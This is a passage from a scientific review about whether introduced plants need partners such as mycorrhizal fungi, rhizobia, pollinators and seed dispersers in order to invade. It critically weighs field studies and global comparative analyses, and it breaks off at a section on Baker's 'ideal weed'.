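### Introduced fungi around southern beeches

All the fungi surveyed so far came from places with pines on or near them. If an introduced fungus can also live with native trees, it can spread where there are no pines, and a pine seed that lands there later may find a partner. The background supply of partners, M0 in the legume model, would then no longer depend on earlier pines. To show this, researchers would need to find the introduced fungus in working partnerships on the roots of native trees that are too far from any pines to be getting the fungus from them.

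In *Co-invasive ectomycorrhizal fungi alter native soil fungal communities* (2023), Mujic, Policelli and colleagues looked for introduced fungi around the roots of southern beeches near Bariloche, Argentina, where *Pinus contorta* and Douglas-fir are invading. They compared beeches surrounded by conifers with beeches at least 10 metres from any conifer.

Most of the introduced fungi seemed to depend on the conifers. Fungi specific to the pine family made up nearly 97% of the ectomycorrhizal DNA around small southern beeches growing inside *P. contorta* plantations, although this figure comes from only three trees. The researchers detected none of these fungi around the same species of beech away from the pines.

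They also identified 28 groups of fungi that they call "naturalized". These occurred in conifer plantations, in undisturbed beech forest and on cleaned beech roots, and their DNA matched that of fungi recorded only with the pine family in its native range. Their share of the DNA did not change significantly with distance from the conifers. Earlier experiments had shown that some introduced fungi, including *Hebeloma hiemale*, can form ectomycorrhizas with southern beeches. The 28 groups are therefore the best candidates for fungi that no longer need a pine.

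The evidence that the fungi are independent of the conifers is still incomplete. Spores from fungi on a conifer can easily travel ten metres, so the beeches might lose some of these fungi if managers removed the conifers. A few of the groups could also be native fungi that nobody had recorded on southern beeches.

The absence of pine fungi from the uninvaded plots is also uncertain, because a soil survey can miss fungi that would colonise a pine seedling. In other studies, seedlings planted in soil from undisturbed beech forest acquired suilloid fungi as far as 600 metres from an invasion. Mujic and colleagues suggest that the spores may have been too scarce for their method to detect, or that their DNA extraction may not have broken the spores open.

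Evidence that the introduced fungi harm native ones is mixed. Native beech fungi made up a smaller share of the DNA near *P. contorta*, but their share was also smaller in uninvaded areas that heavy machinery had cleared, so disturbance could explain the difference.

It is a less likely explanation for the decline of *Mortierella*, a genus of soil moulds that accounted for 71% of the sequences. These moulds were scarcer near the pines but most abundant in the cleared areas. Mujic and colleagues suggest that suilloid fungi compete with them for nutrients. However, the survey measured each fungus's share of the DNA, so when pine fungi multiply, the share of every other fungus falls even if its quantity stays the same. The researchers detected no change in the native fungi near invading Douglas-fir.

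### Pine fungi under eucalypts

Australian eucalypts have ectomycorrhizal fungi of their own, so they too might take up fungi from pines. For *Pine-fungal co-invasion alters whole-ecosystem properties of a native eucalypt forest* (2025), Vietorisz, Nash and colleagues sampled soil and roots beside nine radiata pines and nine eucalypts in a New South Wales forest. *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* were as common beside the eucalypts as beside the pines. Other introduced fungi, such as *Thelephora terrestris*, occurred mainly with the pines.

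The suilloid fungi had evidently spread through the whole stand, but this doesn't show that they can live without pines. The researchers do not know whether the fungi formed working partnerships with the eucalypts or merely grew on or among their roots. Pine roots can extend farther from the trunk than the tree is tall, so some of the roots dug up beside eucalypts may have belonged to pines. All the trees were within 200 metres of a pine plantation, which could keep supplying spores. Researchers could test whether the eucalypts support the fungi by examining the structure of root tips that DNA had confirmed as eucalypt, and by sampling eucalypts far from any pine.

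Some conditions did differ beneath the pines. The topsoil was drier, its bacteria were less diverse, and the soil under larger pines contained fewer kinds of ectomycorrhizal fungi. Pines use a lot of water and drop large amounts of needles, which could cause these differences without introduced fungi. The survey did not include a pine-free eucalypt forest for comparison, so it might have missed changes across the whole stand.

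### The fly agaric in South Africa

The fly agaric, *Amanita muscaria*, has been in South Africa since at least 1874, when collectors found it under pines in Cape Town. In *Equipped for success*, Nickles, Stokes and colleagues (2026) sequenced the genomes of 24 fly agarics from four continents and traced the nine South African ones to a single European lineage. The South African mushrooms were less genetically diverse than the European ones, as expected if they descended from a few arrivals. None of the nine were clones, so the fungus is reproducing sexually there. It now also forms partnerships with pines from Mexico and California.

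There is no clear sign that the fungus has spread to native trees. Nickles and colleagues checked the photographs attached to public records of it in South Africa up to July 2023, and every record suggested an association with pines. Some records came from towns and farm windbreaks, so the fungus can live outside plantations, but apparently only where people have planted pines or pines have spread. Because these records depend on where people go, a few colonies in remote native vegetation could have gone unnoticed.

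Outside South Africa, the fly agaric has been less dependent on pines. Nickles and colleagues cite reports of it growing with a native oak in Colombia, with southern beeches in Chile, and with southern beeches and she-oaks in Australia. The same European lineage was introduced to South Africa, Colombia and Australia. Its apparent dependence on pines in South Africa may therefore reflect which trees grow near the plantations more than an inability to use other hosts.

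## Field studies of honeybees and introduced seed dispersers

Pollinators are easier to study than root fungi, because an ecologist can put a mesh bag over a flower to keep insects out and then count the seeds. Tracking what happens to the seeds is much harder. Few studies of pollinators or seed-carrying animals have measured whether the plant spread faster.

### Two ways to test a pollinator

In an exclusion test, ecologists bag some flowers and leave others open. A mesh that keeps out honeybees can still admit smaller bees. Ecologists compare the number of seeds from open flowers and from flowers bagged in this mesh to estimate how many the plant would lose if honeybees disappeared and other insects visited as often as before. The estimate may be too high, because other bees might visit more often without honeybees.

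The other standard test is to add pollen by hand. Ecologists brush pollen from another plant onto some flowers and compare them with flowers that only insects have visited. If the hand-pollinated flowers produce more seed, the plant was short of pollen. This test can also exaggerate the shortage, because a plant may divert food from its other flowers to the well-pollinated ones, or flower less the following year.

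The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same plant. A weed that depends on honeybees for nearly all its pollen would lose most of its seed in an exclusion test, but if honeybees are abundant, adding pollen by hand might make no difference because the weed already gets enough.

### Honeybees and yellow starthistle in California

Yellow starthistle, a spiny European weed of the daisy family, now covers large areas of the western United States. It produces little seed from its own pollen. Honeybees also came from Europe, and beekeepers had brought them to California by 1853.

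Barthell and colleagues (2001), in *Promotion of seed set in yellow star-thistle by honey bees*, tested whether honeybees increase the thistle's seed set at two mainland sites and on Santa Cruz Island, off southern California. Honeybees were the most common visitors at all three. Covering flower heads with bags whose 3 mm openings kept honeybees out significantly reduced the number of seeds per head at every site. The reduction was smaller on the island, where two species of small native bee often got through the mesh. They also compared plants that had some bagged heads with plants that had none, and found no sign that the bags had exaggerated the effect by causing plants to divert food between heads.

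In 1994 the team repeated the test on the island and added gumplant, a native plant of the same family that grows in the same places and flowers at the same time. On a single July day, observers saw 435 honeybees and 13 other bees on starthistle, but 2 honeybees and 160 other bees on gumplant (Barthell, Thorp and Wenner 2002).

They also tested tocalote, an introduced relative of starthistle that can fertilise itself. If the bags themselves were harming the flower heads, tocalote's bagged heads should have set fewer seeds too. Barthell, Thorp and colleagues (2005), in *Seed Set in a Non-Native, Self-Compatible Thistle on Santa Cruz Island*, found no significant difference in seed set between bagged and open heads. Seed set was above 90% in every treatment, once the published figures are converted back from a transformed scale.

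| Mean weight of a seed head, in grams (one plot per species) | Yellow starthistle | Gumplant (native) | Tocalote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bag | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 5 mm mesh (keeps out the largest bees) | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 3 mm mesh (also keeps out honeybees) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 1 mm mesh (keeps out all bees) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Keeping out honeybees made the starthistle heads 18% lighter, which understates the loss of seed because the weight includes the head itself. The year before, starthistle on the island had never set more than 5% of its seed when all bees were kept out. If the same was true in 1994, an empty head weighed about 0.21 grams, and the 3 mm mesh prevented roughly 70% of the weight gain due to bees. This rough estimate comes from one plot. Island foxes chewed the bags in the second starthistle plot so badly that the researchers treated its results as inconclusive.

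Honeybee pollination therefore accounted for much of starthistle's seed. Barthell and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not directly test whether this helped the plant expand its range. Seeds found in the building materials of old houses suggest that starthistle reached the West before honeybees did, but honeybees may have sped up its spread later.

The distribution of the two thistles gives some further support. Botanists have recorded tocalote on all eight Channel Islands, but conspicuous starthistle populations on only two, Santa Cruz and Santa Catalina, both of which have had honeybees. Two islands are too few to rule out other causes, and Santa Cruz has a long history of farming and ranching, which favours weeds. On the mainland, starthistle seems to be the better invader even though it can't fertilise itself. Barthell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that honeybees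 happened to be abundant there, and to starthistle's flowering into the dry summer, when most other plants have slowed their growth and compete less for water.

### An island without honeybees

Santa Cruz Island later gave invasion biologists a rare experiment, the removal of a partner from a whole landscape. *Biological Control and Eradication of Feral Honey Bee Colonies* (Wenner, Thorp and Barthell, 2009) describes a campaign of about 20 years to eradicate the island's honeybees, which descended from hives that a beekeeper abandoned in the 1880s. By the end of 1993 the team had found more than 200 colonies and destroyed 153 of them. Floods and thickets then made many of the rest unreachable, so the team caught 85 honeybees, put a parasitic varroa mite on each and released them. Swarms became scarce in 1996, and nobody has reported a honeybee on the island since the summer of 2004.

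If starthistle needed honeybees, it should now decline. Wenner and colleagues predicted that it could, but they had not measured a decline. Seeds already in the soil could sustain the population for years or even decades. At least two species of plant-eating fruit fly have also reached the island since 1993 and might reduce starthistle, so a decline would not be clear evidence that it needed the bees.

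Other bees may also replace the honeybees. Thorp (2002) warned that an introduced leafcutting bee, *Megachile apicalis*, might become an important pollinator of starthistle. The bee has been spreading across the island along with the plant. A native sweat bee, *Halictus farinosus*, appeared on starthistle only after honeybees declined.

An experiment after the honeybee removal suggests that starthistle can also draw native bees away from native plants. In *An Island Ecosystem after Honey Bees*, Barthell, Thorp and colleagues cleared the thistle from a patch of gumplant, then put thistles beside some gumplants and extra gumplants beside others. Native bees made significantly fewer visits to the gumplants next to a thistle. The experiment did not measure the thistle's seed set, so it doesn't show whether native bees make up for the loss of honeybees. They may do so only in part, since honeybees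 had made 97% of the visits in 1994.

Honeybees clearly increased yellow starthistle's seed set and may have sped up its invasion. To show that the bees were necessary, ecologists would have to find that starthistle populations without them shrink, after allowing for the old seed and the flies.

### Scotch broom in Washington State

Scotch broom is a European shrub that spreads only by seed. Its flowers stay closed until a heavy enough insect lands on them, then spring open and dust the insect with pollen. They don't close again, so an ecologist can tell which flowers insects have opened without watching them.

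Parker (1996), in *Ecological factors affecting rates of spread in Cytisus scoparius*, studied pollination in four populations in western Washington over three years. On average, insects had opened between 3% and 30% of the flowers, depending on the population and year. When Parker added pollen by hand, fruit set rose significantly in every population in both years of the test, by an average of 280% to 2,620% (about 27 times as much fruit at the upper end). She found no later harm to the plants, so the extra fruit did not seem to reduce the next crop.

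Parker followed marked broom plants in three city fields and three prairies and found that the prairie populations grew faster, even though the city populations received more bee visits. Whatever favoured broom on the prairies, such as better survival of seedlings, mattered more than the shortage of bees. In her model of the invasion, the difference in population growth between prairie and city affected the rate of spread more than differences in how far seeds travelled.

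A plant can evidently be very short of pollen and still invade. Stokes, Buckley and Sheppard (2006), in *A modelling approach to estimate the effect of exotic pollinators*, quote a growth rate of 1.217 from Parker's later work in Washington, meaning that the population grew by about a fifth each year. In the terms of the legume model, R was above 1 with the few bees that visited, so more bees could only have sped up such an invasion. The comparison of prairie and city populations doesn't show that pollination is unimportant, since a prairie population might grow even faster with more bees and a city population more slowly with fewer. Broom does need some pollinator, because it would leave very few seeds if no insects opened its flowers.

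### Bumblebees in Tasmania

The large earth bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, is one of the species New Zealanders imported to pollinate red clover. People first noticed it in Tasmania in 1992. Growers on the Australian mainland have since asked to import it for greenhouse tomatoes, so ecologists have wanted to know whether it makes weeds worse.

One candidate was tree lupin, a nitrogen-fixing shrub from California that has become a serious weed in New Zealand and Chile. Native Tasmanian insects rarely visit it. In *Pollination of the invasive exotic shrub Lupinus arboreus (Fabaceae) by introduced bees*, Stout, Kells and Goulson (2002) found that more of its flowers set seed where either honeybees or bumblebees visited more often. Because honeybees were already pollinating the lupin before bumblebees arrived, the researchers concluded that the spread of bumblebees might not change how much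 seed it produces.

Later writers have sometimes overstated the finding. Stokes and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the arrival of bumblebees increased the lupin's seed set. Stout and colleagues found a relationship between visits and seeds across sites, but they had no seed counts from before 1992 and did not claim that the total had risen.

*Population dynamics of the invasive weed Lupinus arboreus in Tasmania* (2012) tracked plant populations, which few pollination studies have done. It compared the lupin in 1999 and 2010. The total population had grown by 76%, or about 5% a year, despite attempts to control it. Of the populations found in 1999, 43% were gone by 2010, but new ones had more than replaced them. There was no clear evidence that bumblebees had made a difference, though the study could easily have missed an effect because it began seven years after people first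 noticed the bee.

Larger lupin populations tended to have higher seed set in 2010, perhaps because large stands attract more bees. If so, small populations may grow slowly or die out partly for lack of pollen, as in the models with an Allee threshold. But good soil could also produce both large populations and well-filled pods. Inland populations were smaller and more likely to disappear than coastal ones, which suggests that growing conditions had some effect.

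The case for bumblebees is more suggestive for three garden plants. Hingston (2007) notes in *The potential impact of the Large Earth Bumblebee Bombus terrestris* that a Tasmanian list of naturalised plants from the late 1990s did not include the African lily, *Agapanthus praecox*, or the shrub *Rhododendron ponticum*. A few years later, the lily had become a weed around Hobart and people had found many rhododendron seedlings in the west. The butterfly bush, *Buddleja davidii*, had also become more invasive.

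Hingston thinks bumblebees probably caused the change in the rhododendron and may have contributed to the other two. In Hobart, bumblebees were the lily's most common visitors, and they touched its pollen-bearing and pollen-receiving parts far more often than the only other regular visitor. To deposit pollen in a butterfly bush flower, an insect has to reach 5 to 7 mm down a narrow tube. Worker bumblebees have tongues 6.9 to 9.3 mm long. Honeybee tongues are 5.3 to 7.2 mm long, so honeybees should also be able to pollinate at least some of the flowers.

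These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the evidence about spread rests on timing. Garden plants often escape decades after people first grow them, for reasons that include the number of gardens and the age of the plants. Hingston reports no test showing that any of the three plants sets less seed without bumblebees. An easy first test would be to bag some flowers with a mesh that admits honeybees but stops bumblebees.

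Stokes and colleagues report that in Tasmania the same bumblebee increased seed set in greater trefoil but decreased it in Scotch thistle, apparently by taking nectar without pollinating the flowers.

### Weeds that have enough pollen

Purple loosestrife, a European wetland plant that has invaded North America, and wild radish, a common crop weed, both generally need pollen from another plant. Ecologists who tested them found no shortage of pollen. Their flowers attract a wide range of insects, so they can depend on pollinators and still get enough pollen in most places where they grow.

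In a 1997 review of the ecological effects of honeybees, V. M. Butz Huryn argued more broadly, as Stokes and colleagues summarise it, that most weeds don't rely on insects. These plants use wind, fertilise themselves, make seeds without fertilisation or spread from pieces of root and stem, so even large numbers of honeybees can do little for them.

This is probably right about most weed species, but a count of species gives a minor garden weed the same weight as one that covers whole hillsides. Stokes and colleagues name tree lupin, Scotch broom and gorse as Australian weeds that can't fertilise themselves and rely on pollinators, and all three are troublesome shrubs. Honeybees could therefore matter a great deal to a few troublesome weeds even if they are irrelevant to most species.

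A plant that can use its own pollen may still need pollinators. *Honeybees facilitate the invasion of Phyla canescens (Verbenaceae) in Australia* describes a creeping South American weed whose pollen can fertilise flowers on the same plant, but only if an insect moves it. The title also includes the phrase "no bees, no seed". This is true of the seed, but the plant may still invade without bees, because it can also grow from broken pieces of stem, which floods can carry to new ground.

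It is unclear whether introduced plants generally have a greater shortage of pollen than native ones. Burns and colleagues (2019) note that some invasive species clearly lack pollen, but that ecologists still don't know whether the shortage is smaller in successful invaders than in introduced plants that fail to spread. Testing a single weed can't answer this, because ecologists mostly choose weeds that have already succeeded.

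### Why more seed need not mean more plants

A seed becomes a plant only if it lands somewhere it can grow. In a dense stand of broom, thousands of seeds may already lie in the soil under each square metre, unable to grow until an old bush dies and leaves a gap. Better pollination adds seeds without creating more gaps, a constraint ecologists call "microsite limitation".

Parker tested part of this by sowing broom at five densities, from zero to 1,000 seeds per square metre. A smaller share of the seeds became seedlings when she sowed more of them, so doubling the seeds would produce less than twice as many seedlings, even before the seedlings began to compete with one another.

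Stokes and colleagues asked what would happen if better pollination gave broom in Australia more seed. In Barrington Tops National Park, 84% of flowers set fruit after a single honeybee visit, compared with 35% of flowers left open to all visitors. Honeybees were effective pollinators, but many flowers evidently never received a visit that pollinated them well.

The researchers used two kinds of model. The model for a young, uncrowded population assumed unlimited space. The population multiplied by 2.204 each year, and 10% more seed raised that only to 2.241. After ten years, the better-pollinated population would be about 18% larger, or about 11 weeks of growth ahead.

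Hand pollination produced gains much larger than 10%. If fruit set across whole plants rose from 35% to 84%, they would produce 2.4 times as much seed. If growth responded in the same proportion as before, the growth rate would rise to roughly 2.6, and after ten years the population would be more than four times as large as it would otherwise have been, a lead of about two years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a bush can't fill as many pods on every branch as it can on a few well-pollinated ones.

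The model with limited space represents the ground as a grid of sites, each large enough for one adult broom plant. Established plants shade out seedlings, and new plants need an open site. Adding 25% or 50% more seed barely changed the share of sites that broom eventually occupied. Even early in an invasion, sites near existing plants soon had all the seeds they could use.

The two models are compatible because more pollen could help broom take over a valley sooner without increasing how much of the valley it finally covers. The speed also depends on how often seeds become established seedlings. A seed's chance of doing so was 0.060 in the Australian data and 0.001 in the Washington data, which may explain why the Australian population grew so much faster.

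Neither model measured what happened when bees arrived or disappeared. A study in New Zealand came closer, because varroa mites had been killing honeybees there. *Disruption of an exotic mutualism can improve management of an invasive plant* examined whether poorer pollination would help a seed-eating beetle control broom. Between 2004 and 2008, seedfall ranged from 59 to 21,416 seeds per square metre and was closely related to how often honeybees and bumblebees visited the flowers. The researchers expected the beetle eventually to destroy about 73% of the seeds, and used these figures in a population model.

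The beetle and a loss of bees could work together to reduce broom. If the beetle destroyed 73% of the seeds everywhere, the ground that gets the most seed would still receive nearly 5,800 living seeds per square metre, probably far more than it had room for, while the ground that gets the least would receive 16. At that level, losing another half of the seed might well reduce the number of broom plants. A loss of bees is therefore most likely to matter where something else already destroys most of the seed.

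More pollen should help most at the edge of an invasion, where open ground is plentiful and few seeds have built up in the soil. It could also help what Australian ecologists call "sleeper weeds", introduced plants that have naturalised but remain scarce. Stokes and colleagues think a new pollinator poses a greater risk with these plants than with weeds that are already widespread. The Tasmanian garden plants may have been sleeper weeds, though nobody has shown that a lack of bumblebees kept them scarce.

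A direct test would be to sow extra seed in plots at the edge of a stand and inside it, and follow the seedlings until they flower. If the extra seed does not produce more adult plants, adding bees won't increase their number.

### Introduced animals that carry seeds

Ecologists usually study seed-carrying animals by watching them feed and checking their droppings for living seeds. As with boar and pine fungi, finding living seeds shows that an animal can carry them. Whether the plant would have spread without that animal depends largely on whether native animals were already dispersing its seeds.

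The usual example from Hawaii is the firetree, *Morella faya* (formerly *Myrica faya*), which is native to the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands. Portuguese settlers brought it in the late nineteenth century, and it has since invaded large areas of young volcanic soil. The Japanese white-eye, a small songbird introduced to Oʻahu in 1929, eats the fruit and carries the seeds.

The ʻōmaʻo, a native thrush on the island of Hawaiʻi, also eats firetree fruit and could spread the seeds, but it is missing from much of the open country where the tree has spread. White-eyes live almost everywhere. They probably made a large difference where no native fruit-eater remained and a smaller one in forests that still had thrushes. Foresters also helped by planting the tree in the 1920s. Firetree also gets nitrogen from bacteria in its roots, and this great advantage on new volcanic soil does not depend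 on birds.

In Australia, cattle spread prickly acacia (*Acacia nilotica*), a thorny tree from Africa and Asia that Queensland graziers planted to give their livestock shade and fodder. Cattle eat the pods and pass many of the seeds unharmed in moist dung, often far from the tree. Sheep destroy most of the seeds they eat. No native animal seems to have moved the seeds on anything like the same scale as the introduced cattle.

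Whether the acacia needed cattle to spread is less clear. Its pods float, so floods can also carry them along creeks. The trees became much more abundant as graziers replaced sheep with cattle, but the main bursts of new seedlings also followed unusually wet years. Cattle may have spread the seeds and the rain allowed them to grow. Comparing cattle and sheep paddocks with similar rainfall and numbers of old trees would help separate the two effects. In either case, holding cattle in a yard for several days before moving them, so that they pass the seeds there, is a sensible precaution.

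In the 1960s, people introduced a Sri Lankan privet, *Ligustrum robustum*, to Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean. The red-whiskered bulbul, an Asian songbird popular as a cage bird, arrived in about 1972. It eats privet berries and is common in gardens, farmland and scrub, so it can carry seeds from hedges to the edge of the forest.

Réunion has a native bulbul that also eats fruit, as well as native white-eyes, so the privet would probably have had some carriers without the Asian bird. But the native bulbul lives mainly in forest, while people planted the privet mostly around settlements, so the introduced bulbul may have carried seed from the settlements to the forest. The timing is weak evidence, because shrubs planted in the 1960s would have begun to fruit heavily around the time the bird arrived.

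On some islands the native seed dispersers are gone. Jeferson Vizentin-Bugoni and colleagues reported in 2019 that introduced species dominated seed dispersal on Oʻahu and that every bird-plant partnership they recorded was new, which makes it a case of ecological fitting across a whole island. The introduced birds also spread the seeds of native plants, so removing them to slow weeds could leave native trees without dispersers.

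A fleshy-fruited plant that reaches such an island today will probably find a bird to disperse its seeds. The introduced birds are now part of the background supply of partners, M0 in the legume model, so their presence no longer helps explain why one new plant spreads and another doesn't. Their initial absence might still explain why a plant introduced before them was slow to spread at first.

### Plenty of birds, but no invasion

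The countryside around Montpellier, in southern France, has many native birds that eat fruit and spread seeds. Gardeners there have introduced many shrubs with fleshy fruits. Ecologists examined 19 of these species and found that none had become invasive.

Seed dispersal by birds was evidently not enough. A bird can drop a seed a kilometre from a garden, and the seedling can still die in its first dry summer, lose out to established shrubs or be eaten by a grazing animal. Stokes and colleagues quote a conclusion from Richardson and colleagues' review that insect-pollinated plants with small seeds and fleshy fruits should be expected to spread their seeds almost wherever people introduce them. This seems to contradict the finding, but it is only about the spread of seeds.

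Too little time or too few planted shrubs might also explain the result. If each of the 19 had the same chance of becoming invasive as New Zealand's established alien plants, about one in ten, and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 14% chance that none would become invasive. The result is therefore not surprising, and the survey doesn't show that Montpellier is unusually resistant to invasion.

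Sowing seeds of the 19 shrubs in the surrounding countryside would show what limits their spread. If the seedlings died despite plenty of seed, more birds would not help. If the seedlings survived, the birds might be eating the fruit without carrying enough seeds to places where they can grow.

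## Global comparisons of plants that need partners and plants that do not

Ecologists studied pines, figs and starthistle closely because they already suspected that partners mattered to these plants, so these cases can't show how many of the world's introduced plants are held back by a missing partner. To estimate that, ecologists compare hundreds or thousands of species and ask whether plants that use partners have established in fewer places than plants that don't.

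### Why most plants might find partners easily

In 2000, before these large comparisons existed, Richardson and colleagues reviewed the published cases by type of partner. They concluded that insects and birds that visit many kinds of flowers pollinate most introduced plants well enough that a shortage of pollinators is not a major barrier to their spread. Figs and orchids were special cases. The review also found that plants that rely on one particular bird or mammal to carry their seeds are extremely rare. In Australia, cockatoos carry the seeds of introduced pines, which normally travel on the wind.

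Root partners varied more in how much they affected invasions. Arbuscular fungi form partnerships with so many plants that Richardson and colleagues thought they did little to help or hinder invasions, except perhaps on remote islands such as the Galápagos, where these fungi are scarce. A lack of ectomycorrhizal fungi had been a major barrier to invasion, notably for pines in parts of the southern hemisphere. Richardson and colleagues were less definite about nitrogen-fixing bacteria, which invasion researchers had virtually ignored. Many plants can find suitable bacteria almost anywhere, but people had also introduced bacteria on purpose, which changed how easily plants could invade many regions.

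This judgement was based on cases, most of them plants that had established somewhere. It may also become more accurate over time. Richardson and colleagues argued that many regions are getting easier to invade as they accumulate potential partners, so a plant that failed in 1900 for lack of a partner might find one today.

The fynbos, a shrubland in the south-west of South Africa, has no native ectomycorrhizal plants, but 48% of its major invaders are ectomycorrhizal. *Facultative mycorrhizal associations promote plant naturalization worldwide* (Pyšek, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses an estimate that only about 2% of plant species worldwide are ectomycorrhizal. The invaders' fungi almost certainly came from elsewhere, since the fynbos had no native hosts for them. A region with almost no suitable partners can therefore still be heavily invaded once people have brought those partners in.

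Foresters planted pines in South Africa on a scale that few other introduced plants matched, so the 48% does not measure how well ectomycorrhizal plants invade. To judge whether needing these fungi was a handicap, we would have to know how many ectomycorrhizal species people brought to the fynbos and how many failed.

### Legumes with and without rhizobia

Legumes allow a fairer comparison because some species in the family form nodules with rhizobia and others don't. Simonsen, Dinnage and colleagues (2017), in *Symbiosis limits establishment of legumes outside their native range*, matched nodulation records with expert records of where each species grows. Their data covered 3,213 species that form the partnership ("symbiotic" species) and 317 that don't, with the world divided into 51 regions.

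On average, the symbiotic species occurred in 49.7% fewer non-native regions than the non-symbiotic species. Some of that gap could be because people never took certain species abroad, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the species that had established in at least one new region. The gap narrowed but was still 37.1%.

The comparison allowed for the size and latitude of each species' native range, whether the species was woody or annual, and the area of the new region. Latitude can't explain the gap, since it should have favoured the symbiotic species. Non-symbiotic legumes tend to come from near the equator, and legumes from higher latitudes establish abroad more often. A separate analysis that allowed for how closely the species are related gave the same result.

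The number of times people introduced each species is harder to allow for, because nobody has a full record. As a stand-in, Simonsen and colleagues counted the ways people use each plant. Their coefficients imply that, among species with no recorded use (about 70% of the total), forming nodules with rhizobia multiplied the odds of occurring in a given new region by about 0.6. A single human use had a larger effect, multiplying the odds for a non-symbiotic species by about 2.6.

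The gap also narrowed as the number of uses rose. By the same coefficients, it closes between three and four uses, and beyond that the symbiotic species do better. Simonsen and colleagues suggest that people go to more trouble to establish useful plants, for example by inoculating the soil, and that nitrogen fixation then gives the symbiotic species an advantage. This is plausible, but the number of uses is an imperfect measure of effort because one of the 11 categories is "weed", and a plant may be put in that category because it has spread.

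The study also recorded whether a legume can form nodules, not whether it needs them. An average gap of about half could arise if every symbiotic legume were moderately handicapped, or if half of them could not establish anywhere new and the other half had no difficulty. Scotch broom and tree lupin both form nodules and both invade, so not all symbiotic legumes are handicapped.

The preprint *Loss of mutualistic interactions loosens restrictions* gives some evidence about the cause of Simonsen's result. It found that a legume was more likely to have been introduced to a region where a close relative was native, and that this link was weaker for species without mutualists. Close relatives often share rhizobia, so a legume that needs the bacteria is more likely to find them there. Close relatives also tend to grow in similar climates, but that should help legumes with or without mutualists.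 The alternative explanation, that keeping rhizobia makes a plant a weaker competitor, does not obviously predict this pattern.

Legumes, a family of almost 20,000 known species, are therefore hard to fit into the view that partners are rarely a problem outside a few special groups. But establishing in fewer regions is a much weaker effect than the complete failure of a fig without its wasp. For many legumes, a shortage of rhizobia probably lowers the odds of establishment without ruling it out.

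### Root fungi and remote islands

Native island plants mostly arrived without human help, so they can be compared with introduced plants. *Mycorrhizal types influence island biogeography of plants* (Delavaux, Weigelt and colleagues, 2021) compared the flowering plants of 515 mainland regions with those of more than 300 oceanic islands, which were never joined to a mainland.

Arbuscular plants made up a smaller share of the native plants on islands than on mainlands. The shortfall was about 5% relative to ectomycorrhizal plants (which the researchers grouped with heathers and other plants that use a similar type of fungus) and about 10% relative to plants with no root fungi. The second shortfall was larger on more distant islands. Islands that had once been joined to a mainland didn't show this pattern, which suggests that the plants had trouble colonising islands rather than surviving on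 them.

This seems to contradict Richardson and colleagues, who thought arbuscular fungi were the root fungi least likely to limit an invasion, but the difference lies in how the fungi travel. Arbuscular fungi cannot grow without a host and mostly lack adaptations for travelling through the air, whereas many ectomycorrhizal fungi release spores that the wind can carry. A seed that reached a bare volcanic island inside a bird would therefore probably have arrived before any arbuscular fungus, and the fungus's lack of specialisation would not have helped the plant.

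People change this by shipping living plants in soil. Among naturalised plants, the share of arbuscular mycorrhizal plants relative to plants without mycorrhizal fungi was about 10% higher on islands than on mainlands. In an earlier analysis, summarised by Pyšek and colleagues, some of the same researchers found a similar pattern for all root fungi together. They attributed it to plants and fungi being introduced together on islands, and to people disturbing the soil fungi on mainlands.

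The island data fit co-introduction but don't test it, because nobody checked whether the fungi had arrived with the introduced plants. Arbuscular plants are native to islands throughout the world, so an introduced plant may well find the fungi it needs there even if it arrives as clean seed. The pattern may also exist simply because gardeners and farmers brought more arbuscular plants to islands. Delavaux and colleagues write in their summary that the arbuscular share of the naturalised plants rose with an island's isolation, but their test of that trend was not significant (p = 0.25). The test covered 105 islands, compared with 325 for the native plants, so it was less likely to detect a trend.

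### Do facultative plants do better, or have botanists looked at them more?

Pyšek and colleagues studied introduced plants directly, combining records of root fungi with the Global Naturalized Alien Flora, a database of naturalised plants in 843 regions. They asked whether each species had naturalised anywhere and, if so, in how many regions. Their main sample had 3,211 species that had naturalised somewhere and 4,200 that had not.

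Facultative species did better than obligate ones, and both tended to be more likely to have naturalised than plants without root fungi. Moyano, Dickie and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of plant naturalization show that facultative mycorrhizal plants are more likely to succeed*, reported the same order among 1,981 species from Europe and Asia, measured by the number of mainland regions where each had naturalised. The differences disappeared on islands. It is not clear how this fits with the high share of arbuscular mycorrhizal plants that Delavaux and colleagues found among naturalised island plants, although the two studies used different species and measures.

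In both studies, plants without a fungal partner tended to do worst. They should have done best if missing fungi were the main obstacle to naturalisation. The simplest reading is that suitable fungi are common enough for most plants to benefit from them, and that a plant does slightly better if it can also manage without them. This would support Richardson and colleagues.

However, the way botanists classify plants could produce the same order. The more often they sample a species, the more likely they are to find it both with and without fungi, and so to label it facultative. If every root sample from every species had an 80% chance of containing fungi, a species' label would depend largely on how many samples botanists took.

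| Samples examined per species | Labelled obligate | Labelled facultative | Labelled non-mycorrhizal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | Almost none |

Botanists probably sample common, widespread species most often, and people probably carry those species abroad most often. The "facultative" plants would then have naturalised most widely and the "non-mycorrhizal" ones least, even if the plants did not differ. Sampling is unlikely to explain the whole result, because some plants do differ, such as the cabbage family, which lacks root fungi. A fair test would compare species that botanists had sampled equally often.

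Pyšek and colleagues' findings on ectomycorrhizal plants are also difficult to reconcile. Their summary describes these plants as more likely to naturalise than plants without fungi, but in the detailed results, ectomycorrhizal perennials were less likely to have naturalised than either arbuscular plants or plants without fungi. None of the ectomycorrhizal species were annuals.

The same plant group can also look successful or unsuccessful at naturalising depending on whether it is compared with the whole world's flora or only with species whose roots botanists have examined. Compared with the world's flora, both ectomycorrhizal plants and plants without fungi were over-represented among naturalised species, while orchids and heathers were under-represented. But the examined species are not typical of that flora. About 43% of those in the main sample have naturalised somewhere, and much of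 the information comes from Europe and the former Soviet Union.

### Baker's ideal weed and the dependent pine

In the 1960s and 1970s, the botanist Herbert Baker listed the traits of an "ideal weed". Such a plant can fertilise itself, and when it crosses with other plants, wind or unspecialised insects carry its pollen. Ecologists have since extended the idea to mutualists in general. The extended ideal-weed hypothesis predicts that invasive plants depend less on mutualists than other plants do, because a shortage of partners is less likely to stop a plant that depends less on them.

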